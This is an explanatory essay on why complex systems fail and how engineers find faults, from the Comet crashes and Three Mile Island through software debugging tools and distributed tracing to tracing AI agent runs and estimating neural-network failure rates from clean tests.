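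The regulator also planned to require two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* quotes a 1956 rule that called for fatigue tests on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". This prevented a strength test from making a cabin look more durable than it was. A redesigned Comet began to carry passengers in 1958.

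This is a good reply, but engineers fixed the design only after 56 people had died. After the first accident, they modified whatever they could imagine might be wrong, and this did not prevent the second. The later investigation succeeded because the broken metal kept traces of how it had failed, another Comet failed in the same way under test, and the airlines could ground the rest of the fleet while engineers worked on the design.

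## Why do plants built from well-understood parts still have accidents?

The Comet broke up because engineers had misjudged one part of it, the metal around the windows. In other accidents, the people in charge understood each part well enough, and the harm came from how the parts affected one another. The American sociologist Charles Perrow became interested in accidents of this kind after the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he argued that some systems are bound to have such accidents, however good the staff and equipment.

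### Interaction and coupling

Perrow developed this idea into normal accident theory in a 1984 book and later summarised it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. The theory classifies systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled.

Interactions are linear if a failure affects other parts in ways that people expect. On an assembly line, a broken machine holds up the stations after it, and everyone can see why. Interactions are complex if failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in one can appear as an odd temperature in the other.

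Tight coupling means trouble spreads from one part to the next faster than people can step in. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can hold back the water once the wall gives way. A university is loosely coupled because a colleague can replace an absent teacher, and students can take courses in a different order.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | dams | nuclear plants, chemical plants |
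| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines, post offices | universities |

A normal accident happens in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact unexpectedly and too quickly for the operators to work out what is happening. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He considers most accidents to be component failures, in which something breaks and causes harm that people could have anticipated and prevented.

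These systems also need to be managed in two conflicting ways. Because they are tightly coupled, the response to a fault has to be fast and coordinated, which requires central control. But their parts also interact in complex ways, so operators need to be able to act independently, since only people close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of faults. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without redesigning the system.

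### Three Mile Island

In the reactor at Three Mile Island, pumps pushed water under high pressure through the core, where nuclear fuel heated it. The hot water passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, with a cushion of steam at the top, kept the pressure steady. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser.

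At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped.

| Time since the pumps stopped | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The reactor's water heats up, and a relief valve opens to lower the pressure. | This is the normal response. |
| 8 seconds | Control rods stop the chain reaction, but the fuel still gives off heat. | This is normal too. |
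| 13 seconds | The relief valve sticks open, and the reactor starts to lose water. | An indicator shows that the valve has been sent the signal to close, so the operators believe it is shut. |
| 14 seconds | Emergency pumps are running, but two closed valves block their water. | The operators see that the pumps are running. |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection automatically starts to add water to the reactor. | The level in the pressuriser is rising. |
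| 5 minutes | The operators have cut the injection back, and the reactor is still losing water. | They believe the reactor has too much water. |
| 8 minutes | An operator opens the two closed valves. | One fault seems to be solved. |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The operators shut another valve in the same pipe, which stops the leak. | Someone who has just arrived suspects the relief valve. |

The water level in the pressuriser was misleading because of where the leak was. As the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill up, because without its cushion of steam a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. One supervisor later said that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about". About half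 the core melted, but the building around the reactor held and nobody died of radiation injuries.

Perrow counts four failures: the loss of the main water supply, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator. He thinks the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but said that this did not explain the accident's fundamental causes. The commission found that the operators' training had left them unprepared.

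### How safety devices can add danger

Three of the four failures involved safety equipment. The relief valve protected the reactor from high pressure, and the closed valves were part of an emergency supply. The plant had added the indicator after an earlier failure of the relief valve, but to save money, it installed one that showed only the signal to the valve, not the valve's position. So many alarms went off during the accident that the operators had to silence some. Staff also avoided a backup cooling system because they feared it would leak radioactive material. Perrow concludes that safety features make a system more complex, which creates more ways for it to fail.

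A spare part can also provide less protection than it appears to. Suppose a rocket has two seals that each fail once in 1,000 launches. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million launches. But if cold weather stiffens both seals, the second adds little protection. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the space shuttle Challenger as an example. When one seal failed, it caused its backup to fail too, and the managers who approved the cold-weather launch had relied too much on having two.

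However, Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers can make a system safer without adding spare parts. They can replace a toxic chemical with a harmless one or remove unnecessary connections, which may make the system simpler. Perrow's argument therefore shows that extra safety devices have drawbacks, but not that all attempts to improve safety are self-defeating.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

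Perrow's own article includes evidence that people had foreseen the accident he called unforeseeable. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency injection. The reactor was running at only 9% capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wanted to warn other plants, but their memo was still circulating inside the company when the accident happened. An engineer at another utility had separately described much the same sequence of events in a report to the regulator.

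Perrow replies that important warnings stand out only in hindsight. The regulator received about 2,000 incident reports a year and had no good way to analyse them. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox told plants to keep the injection running. A few months later this proved dangerous at another plant, and the company largely reversed its advice.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident and that management failures explain it. His argument is the stronger one for this accident, because several engineers already understood the dangerous combination and the industry failed to get their knowledge to the control room. Perrow's reply is stronger for combinations that nobody has yet seen or imagined.

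### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, and called them high reliability organisations. They chose air traffic control, an electricity grid and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe interviewing and observing the crews of two carriers as they trained and crossed the Pacific.

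Nobody on an aircraft carrier knows every task needed to fly its planes safely. Almost the whole crew changes every forty months or so, and manuals explain individual tasks better than they explain how to fit them together. The crew learns to fit them together through constant practice. When the Navy shortened one ship's training by two weeks, researchers saw an increase in risk.

The crew also check one another's work. A landing aircraft catches one of four cables across the deck, and the machine attached to that cable absorbs the force. Sailors set all four machines for the aircraft's weight, because it may catch any of the cables. Too high a setting can tear the hook off the aircraft, and too low a setting can let it roll into the sea. As many as a dozen people listen to the settings over the radio and speak up if one sounds wrong. Aircraft had landed this way on the carrier Enterprise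 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flights if he sees danger, and the Navy does not punish him if he is wrong.

These habits are plausible reasons for the good record, but the study can't show that they caused it, because researchers who visit only safe organisations do not know whether unsafe ones have the same habits. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the Berkeley team studied subunits, which may not represent their larger organisations. Enterprise itself had recently run aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because of a difficult exercise.

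Leveson and colleagues add that the aircraft carriers had unusual advantages. Researchers studied them in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without losing much. The carriers' technology changed slowly, and La Porte wrote elsewhere that people in such organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing. If so, the carriers are evidence that collective understanding helps keep a system safe, but they don't show that good habits can make up for knowledge that nobody has.

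### Sagan and nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. The military seemed a good test of the optimists' theory because it had strict discipline, money for backups and strong reasons to avoid an accident.

One of Sagan's cases is a B-52 bomber that crashed in 1968 near the American base at Thule in Greenland while carrying four hydrogen bombs. The base had a radar to warn of Soviet missiles, and the bomber was circling nearby so that its crew could report whether the base still existed if communications failed. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed the base and looked like the attack that the bomber was there to confirm, so the extra safeguard had created a new way to get a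 false warning.

According to Perrow, Sagan found that normal accident theory explained the record better. Sagan also argued that organisations fail to learn because their members have limited time and attention and groups within them protect their own interests. As a result, training was often ineffective and people drew the wrong lessons from accidents.

Perrow had a stake in this debate. Leveson and colleagues note that because no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, readers can take Sagan's near misses as evidence of either luck or strong defences. Sagan's evidence about learning is harder to dismiss. High reliability organisations are supposed to stay safe by learning from small errors, and this fails if people have reasons to hide or misread them.

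### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues argue that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it is likely to do what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that makes its product without interruption but poisons its neighbours is reliable and unsafe.

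One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The software took this signal to mean the spacecraft had landed, as its specification required, and switched off the engines while it was still in the air. No part had broken, so backup parts and larger safety factors would not have helped. The designers had failed to consider how the legs and the software would interact.

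Leveson and colleagues therefore treat safety as a problem of control, in an approach Leveson calls STAMP. Engineers identify constraints that the system must never violate, such as keeping the power off while the door to a high-voltage source is open. They then check who or what enforces each constraint, what information that controller receives, and how its picture of the system could become wrong. They apply the same analysis to managers and regulators.

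At Three Mile Island, one such constraint was that water must always cover the core. The operators could not enforce it because they had no direct measurement of the water level and a misleading indicator for the valve. Babcock & Wilcox could have corrected their understanding of the plant by passing on what had happened at Davis-Besse. This explanation leads to specific repairs, whereas Perrow's main advice is to abandon, shrink or redesign the most dangerous systems.

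After almost any accident, someone can name a constraint that nobody enforced, so STAMP should be judged by whether engineers who use it find such gaps beforehand and have fewer accidents. Leveson and colleagues report that they have applied it to NASA, missile defence and surgery, but they do not compare accident rates with and without it. The method also can't guarantee that its users will think of every dangerous interaction.

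### Are Perrow's categories any use?

Perrow's categories are hard to measure. Leveson and colleagues quote a footnote in his book where he admits that he may have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents. If so, explaining the accidents by where those systems sit on his chart would be circular. His 1981 article also treated "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as the same thing.

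Experts also disagree about which accidents fit Perrow's theory. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl met his criteria, but Perrow says neither was a system accident, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. He excludes Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill for the same reason. This leaves his theory with few famous examples apart from Three Mile Island, and Hopkins disputes that example.

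Perrow's chart lists chemical plants separately from manufacturing and close to nuclear plants, which answers Leveson and colleagues' objection that he rates manufacturing as low-risk although chemical plants have many accidents. They also cite the excellent safety record of airliners against him. Perrow can reply that he called normal accidents inevitable, not common, though this makes his theory difficult to refute. The chart therefore predicts accident rates poorly, but it is still useful to look for complexity and coupling in a particular design, as Leveson and colleagues accept.

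### Buying time

Looser coupling can reduce harm without anyone understanding the system better. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least five miles apart in many areas. If one aircraft is flying 60 miles an hour faster than the one ahead, the controller has five minutes to notice and correct the problem, whatever caused it. The five-second halt during the Flash Crash also gave people time to react before they knew the cause.

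Reactor designs differ in the same way. Perrow reports that the steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other firms' designs. The operators at Three Mile Island took eight minutes to find the closed valves. That would have been fast enough in the slower designs, though it would not have fixed the stuck relief valve.

Distance from people also limits the harm from an accident. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as deadly. Different conditions, such as the wind or the number of people nearby, kept them from becoming catastrophes.

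Looser coupling has drawbacks. Widely spaced aircraft use airports less efficiently, and Perrow cautions that loose links between organisations can keep warnings from getting through, as happened after the Davis-Besse incident. The remedy is to make problems spread more slowly without delaying information.

People also need to know which state is safe. A sailor can stop a landing on a carrier because the pilot can usually fly around and try again. At a busy airport, the same manoeuvre has brought aircraft dangerously close to others taking off from a crossing runway. A reactor is even harder to make safe. At Three Mile Island, the chain reaction stopped within seconds, but the core needed cooling for days.

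## How did programmers learn to find faults in software too large to understand?

Programmers can usually rerun a program that crashes as many times as necessary and watch it more closely each time, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had to work out what was wrong while the reactor was losing water. Programmers have spent more than seventy years building tools that exploit this advantage, and they use them to repair programs that nobody understands as a whole.

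### Why even the authors lose track

A program branches wherever it does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. Two independent branches in a row give four paths through the program, three give eight, and n give 2ⁿ.

| Independent branches | Possible paths | Time to test them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
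| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.2 billion billion | more than 36,000 years |

A large program has thousands of branches. Many depend on one another, which rules out some paths through the program, but loops add more, and nobody can examine them all.

People noticed that software could be too large to understand long before neural networks became common. According to an essay in Eurozine, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky pointed out in 1967 that several people often wrote a program together without any of them understanding all of it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum said in 1976 that most of a large system's programmers had left by the time it came into use. One of his later examples, a simulation of the world economy called Globus, had about 10,000 lines of code, while the Firefox web browser has about 10 million.

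Weizenbaum also thought, too pessimistically, that people could no longer make substantial changes to such systems without breaking them. Programmers change Firefox every day, and it mostly keeps working.

A fault seldom depends on the whole path through a program. In 2004 Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failures in medical devices, a browser and other software. Each failure required only a few conditions to hold at once, and never more than six. Testing is therefore useful even when a program has far too many paths to try them all. A program with 20 on-off settings has more than a million combinations, but eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two settings.

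### From memory dumps to stack traces

Early programmers could see very little of what their programs did. On the EDSAC, a computer that started work in Cambridge in 1949, they used "post-mortem" routines that printed part of the machine's memory after a program failed. The printout, which became known as a memory dump, showed the numbers the program had been working on when it stopped, but not how it had arrived at them. In 1951 Stanley Gill, one of the EDSAC's programmers, described a routine that printed a letter for each instruction as the machine carried it out, so people could also see the order of events.

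By the early 1960s, programmers could examine a program partway through a run. With a debugger such as DDT, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they could set a breakpoint, an instruction at which the program would pause. They could then inspect the program's memory, change a value, and let it continue.

A stack trace shows how a program reached the point where it failed. Programmers divide a program into functions, named pieces that each do one job and can call on others. The computer keeps a list, called the stack, of the functions that have started but not finished, and the trace is a copy of that list from the moment of failure. Suppose a bank's program crashes in a function called "divide", and the trace shows that "monthly report" called "average payment", which called "divide". By reading only those three functions out of the program's million lines, the programmer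 can guess that the report tried to average the payments of a customer who had made none, which means dividing by zero.

However, the stack lists only unfinished functions. If a function stored a wrong number an hour ago and then finished, it won't appear in the trace.

### Finding one change among a thousand

Sometimes a programmer knows only that last month's version of a program worked and today's does not. Suppose 1,000 changes were made in between. She tests the version that contains the first 500. If it fails, one of those 500 caused the fault, and if it works, a later change did. Each further test halves the remaining group, so she finds the faulty change in ten tests. A million changes would take only twenty. Git, a widely used program for storing versions of code, has automated this search since 2005.

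The programmer can do this without knowing how the program works, but she needs a test that reliably distinguishes a working version from a broken one, and the fault has to remain in every version after the one that introduced it.

### Delta debugging

Halving can fail when a fault needs several circumstances together, because they may be split between the two halves. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes a method for these cases called delta debugging. One of its examples is a crash in an early version of the Mozilla browser, which occurred when a user printed a certain web page. The recorded session contained 95 user actions, and the page had 896 lines.

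For example, suppose a session has only eight actions, and the browser crashes only if the user opens the print window (action 3) and clicks Print (action 6). The computer replays parts of the session and checks whether each part crashes the browser.

| Actions replayed | Crash? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | no | the crash needs actions from both halves |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, separately | no | none of these pairs is enough |
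| 3–8 | yes | 1 and 2 can go |
| 3, 4, 7 and 8 | no | 5 and 6 can't both go |
| 3–6 | yes | 7 and 8 can go |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6, separately | no | no single action is enough |
| 4, 5 and 6 | no | 3 has to stay |
| 3, 5 and 6 | yes | 4 can go |
| 3 and 6 | yes | 5 can go, and the search ends |

If neither half reproduces the crash, the computer tries smaller pieces. It tests each piece alone, then tests the whole set with each piece removed in turn. Whenever a smaller set still causes the crash, the computer continues with that set.

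In the real case, 39 tests reduced the 95 actions to three in 25 minutes: pressing Alt+P, pressing the mouse button on Print, and releasing it. Testing every possible selection of the 95 actions would have taken about 4 × 10²⁸ tests. Another 57 tests reduced the web page to a single line, which created a menu that let users choose more than one item.

The method needs far fewer tests than a complete search because it guarantees a weaker result. Removing any one of the remaining actions will stop the crash, but removing two at once might leave a smaller set that still causes it. In the worst case, the method needs n² + 3n tests for n actions, or 9,310 tests for 95 actions.

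Cleve and Zeller also applied the method to changes in a program's code. A new version of GDB, a debugger, had stopped working properly with another program. The two versions differed in 8,721 places, and most mixtures of old and new code would not run. The search took 470 tests of about three minutes each, or roughly a day. It took about four hours when the computer kept changes to the same function together. Zeller had explained the year before that the failure occurred because GDB now printed "argument list" instead of "arguments", the wording the other program relied on.

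Delta debugging identifies the circumstances of a failure, but not the mistake in the code. The line that created the menu was legal, so someone still had to find out what was wrong with Mozilla's code for printing it. But they only had to follow the browser through three actions and one line.

Cleve and Zeller call something a cause only if the failure disappears without it, and they argue that only an experiment can prove this. Programmers can run such an experiment hundreds of times in an afternoon, whereas the investigators of the Comet crashes had to build a water tank and destroy an aircraft to run one.

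### Watching a live system

Some programs fail only on busy servers with real customers, where programmers can't experiment freely because pausing a program at a breakpoint would interrupt the service. In 2004 Sun Microsystems engineers Bryan Cantrill, Michael Shapiro and Adam Leventhal presented DTrace, a tool for examining such systems while they run.

DTrace can record what happens at tens of thousands of points, called probes, in the operating system and other programs. It inserts its recording code only when someone switches a probe on, so unused probes don't slow the server down. Users write short scripts that state what to record and when. The scripting language has no loops, so a careless script can't run forever and block the server.

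Engineers could now follow a problem from one program into another, or into the operating system, without restarting anything. In their paper, Sun's engineers describe a slow server with well over a hundred users. They traced much of the wasted work to a small program that displayed share prices on users' desktops. Nobody had suspected it because the symptoms appeared in a different program.

### Recording a failure and replaying it

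Other faults appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. Suppose an account holds $100, and one part of a program adds $50 while another subtracts $30. If both parts read the balance before either writes its result, the account ends up with $150 or $70 instead of $120. The error may occur once in ten thousand runs, and pausing the program at a breakpoint changes the timing and may prevent it.

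Mozilla's developers lost a lot of time to faults that were hard to reproduce, and built a tool called rr to catch them. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain that a processor mostly does the same thing if it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs. So rr records only the data that enters the program from outside, such as the contents of a file, and the exact points at which the computer switched from one part of the program to another. During a replay, rr supplies the recorded data at the same points, and the program repeats the failure exactly.

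Programmers can also use rr to run a recording backwards from the wrong balance to the instruction that wrote it, even if the function containing that instruction finished long ago. This makes up for the main weakness of stack traces, which is that they omit functions that have already finished.

Recording slows some programs much more than others. In four of the five tasks that O'Callahan and colleagues measured, the program took between 1.5 and 1.8 times as long when recorded. The fifth task, compiling a large program with eight jobs at once, took almost eight times as long because rr lets only one part of a program run at a time, so that it can record the order of events. For the same reason, rr can't reproduce certain faults that arise only when several processor cores work at once. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) objects that rr's recordings are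 quite large, though O'Callahan and colleagues report that storage has not been a concern in practice.

### Following one request across many machines

A stack trace covers one program on one machine. A single Google search in 2010 could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. When one service calls another, the second machine starts a new stack unconnected to the first. An engineer who knew that a search was slow could not tell which service was responsible. Even the most experienced engineers often guessed wrong, according to *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010).

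Google built a tracing system called Dapper to solve this. It gives each incoming request a random number, the trace identifier, and every service passes this number on with any further request it makes. (The Consolidated Audit Trail's code for each customer links records from different firms in a similar way.) The record of each piece of work, called a span, contains the trace identifier, the span's own number, the number of its parent (the span that requested it), and its start and end times.

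With these records, engineers can reconstruct the whole request. The following example uses invented times:

| Span | Parent | Start (milliseconds) | End (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the front end | none | 0 | 200 |
| B, the spelling check | A | 5 | 25 |
| C, the search service | A | 5 | 195 |
| D, the first part of the index | C | 10 | 40 |
| E, the second part of the index | C | 10 | 190 |

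The search took 200 milliseconds because A waited for C, and C waited for E. A's team can now take the problem to E's team.

Most of Google's programmers did not have to do anything to make this work. Nearly all their programs communicated through the same few libraries, so the Dapper team could add the tracing code there. Its core was fewer than 1,000 lines in C++ and fewer than 800 in Java.

Tracing every request would have slowed Google's services, so Dapper recorded only a sample. Its team measured the effect on a group of web search machines.

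| Share of requests traced | Change in average response time |
|---|---|
| all | +16.3% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.4% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.4% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.1% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.1% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.2% |

The measurements had an error of 2.5 percentage points, so the slowdown was too small to detect when Dapper traced one request in 16 or fewer. Its first version for general use traced one in 1,024. Dapper had to keep or discard all of a request's spans together, because a random selection of spans from different requests would be useless.

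Sigelman and colleagues argue that sampling does little harm in busy services, because anything important that happens once will happen thousands of times. This is reasonable for slow responses but less so for rare failures. If a problem affects 10,000 requests a day, engineers will almost certainly have a trace of it within a day. If it affects only ten, their chance of having one is about 1%, however serious the problem is. Google was therefore moving to a scheme that traced a larger share of requests in quieter services, but this doesn't help with rare failures in busy ones.

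Even a complete trace may not contain the cause. A request can be slow because it waited in a queue behind other requests, which are recorded in separate traces. When a service processed several requests together, Dapper attributed all the work to one of them. It also didn't record the contents of messages, which could be private, unless programmers chose to add information. So engineers could find a slow service more easily than one that promptly gave a wrong answer. Sigelman and colleagues say that Dapper was generally more useful for improving speed than for finding faults.

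### OpenTelemetry and AI agents

A trace breaks off at any service that doesn't pass the identifier on. Google could avoid this because its programs shared the same libraries, but most companies combine software from many suppliers, whose tracing tools used to be incompatible. In 2019 two open-source projects merged to form OpenTelemetry, a common standard for traces and other measurements. Ben Sigelman, who had worked on Dapper, helped create OpenTelemetry.

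The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees OpenTelemetry, declared it ready for widespread use in May 2026. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports more than 1.36 billion downloads of OpenTelemetry's JavaScript package in twelve months. There are fewer users than downloads because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but the standard is clearly in wide use.

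Developers now apply the same method to AI agents. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, one span covers the agent's whole run, and other spans cover its calls to a neural network and to tools. *AI Agent Observability*, published by Sentry, which sells monitoring software, describes a case in which ordinary monitoring records a successful answer to a user's question in 4.2 seconds. The agent had called the network five times, and on the third call the network chose the wrong tool. The tool returned outdated information, which the network then summarised accurately. A developer can trace the mistake to the third call by reading the record of the run.

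These conventions are less settled than the rest of the standard. OpenTelemetry describes its traces, logs and metrics as generally available, but the conventions for AI were still marked "Development" in May 2026, according to Greptime (2026). Recording what the agent read and wrote is optional, because messages may contain personal information. Cloudflare's *Tracing* describes two tools for building agents on its platform, only one of which stores messages by default. Without the messages, a developer may know which step went wrong but not what the agent had been told. Even a trace with every message records each call to the network as a single step, and tracing what happens inside the network is a separate problem.

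### Causing failures on purpose

Engineers can also look for weaknesses before an accident exposes them. When Netflix moved its video service to rented machines in Amazon's data centres, it had to expect some of them to fail without warning. Around 2010 its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off machines at random while customers are using them. They ran it during working hours, when people were available to repair any damage. Programmers knew this would happen, so they had a strong reason to build services that could survive the loss of a machine.

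Netflix later developed this into a method called chaos engineering. Engineers choose a measure of whether the service is working, such as how many people start a video each second. They predict that it won't change when a certain part fails, then make that part fail for a small group of users and compare them with a similar, unaffected group. If the measure drops, they have found a weakness and can stop the experiment. Such experiments can reveal that a backup depends on the machine it is meant to replace, which might be hard to find by reading the code.

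In September 2015 a fault in one of Amazon's main data centre regions disrupted many internet companies. Netflix reported only a brief interruption and credited its rehearsals, in which it shut down whole regions. Netflix was assessing its own method, but the explanation is plausible because its staff had already moved customers to other regions many times.

The method works only where a small failure does little harm and people can quickly undo it. Netflix can risk interrupting a few films, but randomly closing valves at a working nuclear plant would be too dangerous. Plant operators have to practise on simulators, which include only the failures that someone has thought of.

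### Reviews without blame

After a serious failure, many software companies hold a review and write down what happened. John Allspaw, then an engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in 2012 that these reviews should be "blameless", meaning that engineers describe what they did, what they knew and why it seemed sensible, without being punished for it. He reasoned that people who fear punishment hide the details that others need to prevent the next failure. Scott Sagan had found the same problem in his study of nuclear weapons.

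A failure at GitLab, a company that stores other people's code, shows what such a review can uncover. Late at night on 31 January 2017, an engineer accidentally deleted the files on the main database while trying to repair a backup one. GitLab lost about six hours of customers' data. Its review, which didn't name the engineer, looked beyond his mistake and found that the regular backups had been failing for some time because of a mismatch between software versions. The mail server had rejected the emails meant to warn staff. GitLab recovered most of its data only because someone had happened to make a copy that afternoon.

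Controlled comparisons provide little evidence that blameless reviews reduce failures. Companies that hold them also tend to spend more on testing and backups, which could itself explain a lower failure rate. But the case for these reviews also rests on what companies learn, since GitLab could not have repaired its backups without knowing they were broken.

### How people really debug

Advanced tools account for less of everyday debugging than their history suggests. Marc Eisenstadt of the Open University asked programmers for stories about their most difficult bugs and published his analysis in 1997. Half of the difficulties arose because the cause was far from the symptom, in time or in the code, or because the bug made the programmer's tools unusable. Almost 80% of the methods in the stories involved gathering data, for instance by making the program print messages as it ran, or working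 through the code by hand. People remember unusual bugs, so the stories show where debugging becomes hard, not what it is typically like.

In 2018 Moritz Beller and colleagues surveyed 176 developers and recorded how 458 used the debuggers in their programming software. Many preferred printing messages to using a debugger, and few knew or used the debuggers' advanced features. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) notes that these results match earlier findings and that most developers have had little or no training in debugging.

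Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, watched twelve professional developers work on 17 tasks, mostly in their own code. The developers reproduced the fault, worked out what was going on, wrote a repair and checked it. They spent most of their effort working out what was going on, but learned only enough about the program to repair the fault. One worked on the core of an operating system with more than a million lines and said he knew less than 5% of it. He still fixed a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, in 2 hours and 25 minutes.

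These developers often began with vague guesses, which they refined as they learned more. They also asked colleagues and read the history of the code, so they relied on what other people knew as well as on tools. The sample was small, and the researchers had to arrange most sessions in advance, so they didn't see anyone deal with an emergency. *Debugging Behaviour of Embedded-Software Developers* (2017), another small study, found that successful developers considered several possible causes. In 11 of 18 successful attempts, they also avoided changing more than one function between tests. If a developer changes three functions at once and the fault disappears, she doesn't know which change removed it.

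### Five conditions for debugging

The developer who knew less than 5% of his program could repair it because he could answer a few narrow questions about it. Five conditions make such questions answerable.

| Condition | How programmers meet it |
|---|---|
| They can reproduce the fault. | bug reports with exact steps, rr |
| They can localise the cause. | stack traces, halving, delta debugging, Dapper |
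| Someone has written down the intended behaviour. | specifications, automated tests |
| They can isolate parts. | functions, separate services, fault injection |
| They can check a repair for side effects. | repeating old tests, gradual release |

Ordinary software often lacks one or more of them. A fault may depend on rare timing, on a customer's private data, or on a memory chip that occasionally changes a digit. If programmers cannot reproduce the fault, they cannot be sure that a repair has worked, because the fault might not have come back yet.

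The cause is hardest to find in the cases Eisenstadt's programmers described. A function may write past the end of its own memory and damage a number that belongs to another function. The program then crashes hours later in code that has no fault.

Most of the intended behaviour of a large program is never written down. Nobody had specified that GDB must print "arguments", so the programmer who changed the wording broke no rule. A specification can also be wrong. The software that caused the loss of the Mars Polar Lander met its specification, so a test based on it would have passed.

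Programmers try to isolate parts by letting them communicate only in agreed ways, but parts still share machines, data and assumptions. At Knight Capital, a flag shared by old and new software restarted an abandoned function. Even programs written separately may fail together. Aircraft makers sometimes have different teams write several versions of the same control software, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions of a program that students had written independently. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

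Repairs often cause new faults. In 2011 Zuoning Yin and colleagues examined a sample of repairs made to four large operating systems after release, and found that between 15% and 24% were themselves faulty. Rerunning old tests after a repair catches some of these mistakes, but only those that an existing test can reveal.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update used 21 pieces of data, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's earlier tests had missed this because they accepted any value for the last piece, so the program never read it. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand because they could no longer start properly. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. It has since begun releasing such updates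 in stages, so a similar mistake should reach far fewer computers before someone notices it.

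## Are the failures of neural networks harder to predict?

CrowdStrike tested its software before the update that crashed 8.5 million computers, but none of its tests covered the case that failed. Every tester has this problem, because users will bring cases that nobody tried. The problem is more serious with large neural networks, because nobody can yet inspect their mechanism for faults and most of the evidence comes from tests. It therefore matters how much a test without failures shows, which can be calculated the same way for any system.

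### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital tries out a network that recommends drug doses, and its doctors check n recommendations and find none dangerous. If each recommendation has a chance p of being dangerous, the chance that one is safe is 1 − p. If the cases are independent, the chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The hospital wants to know how large p could be before this clean result would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%, so they set

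(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on p | Dangerous recommendations a year at that bound, if the network makes a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
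| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true rate p may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show this. If p were exactly at the bound, one hospital in twenty would still see no failures in its n cases. A single failure among the n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

### Reliability that no test can establish

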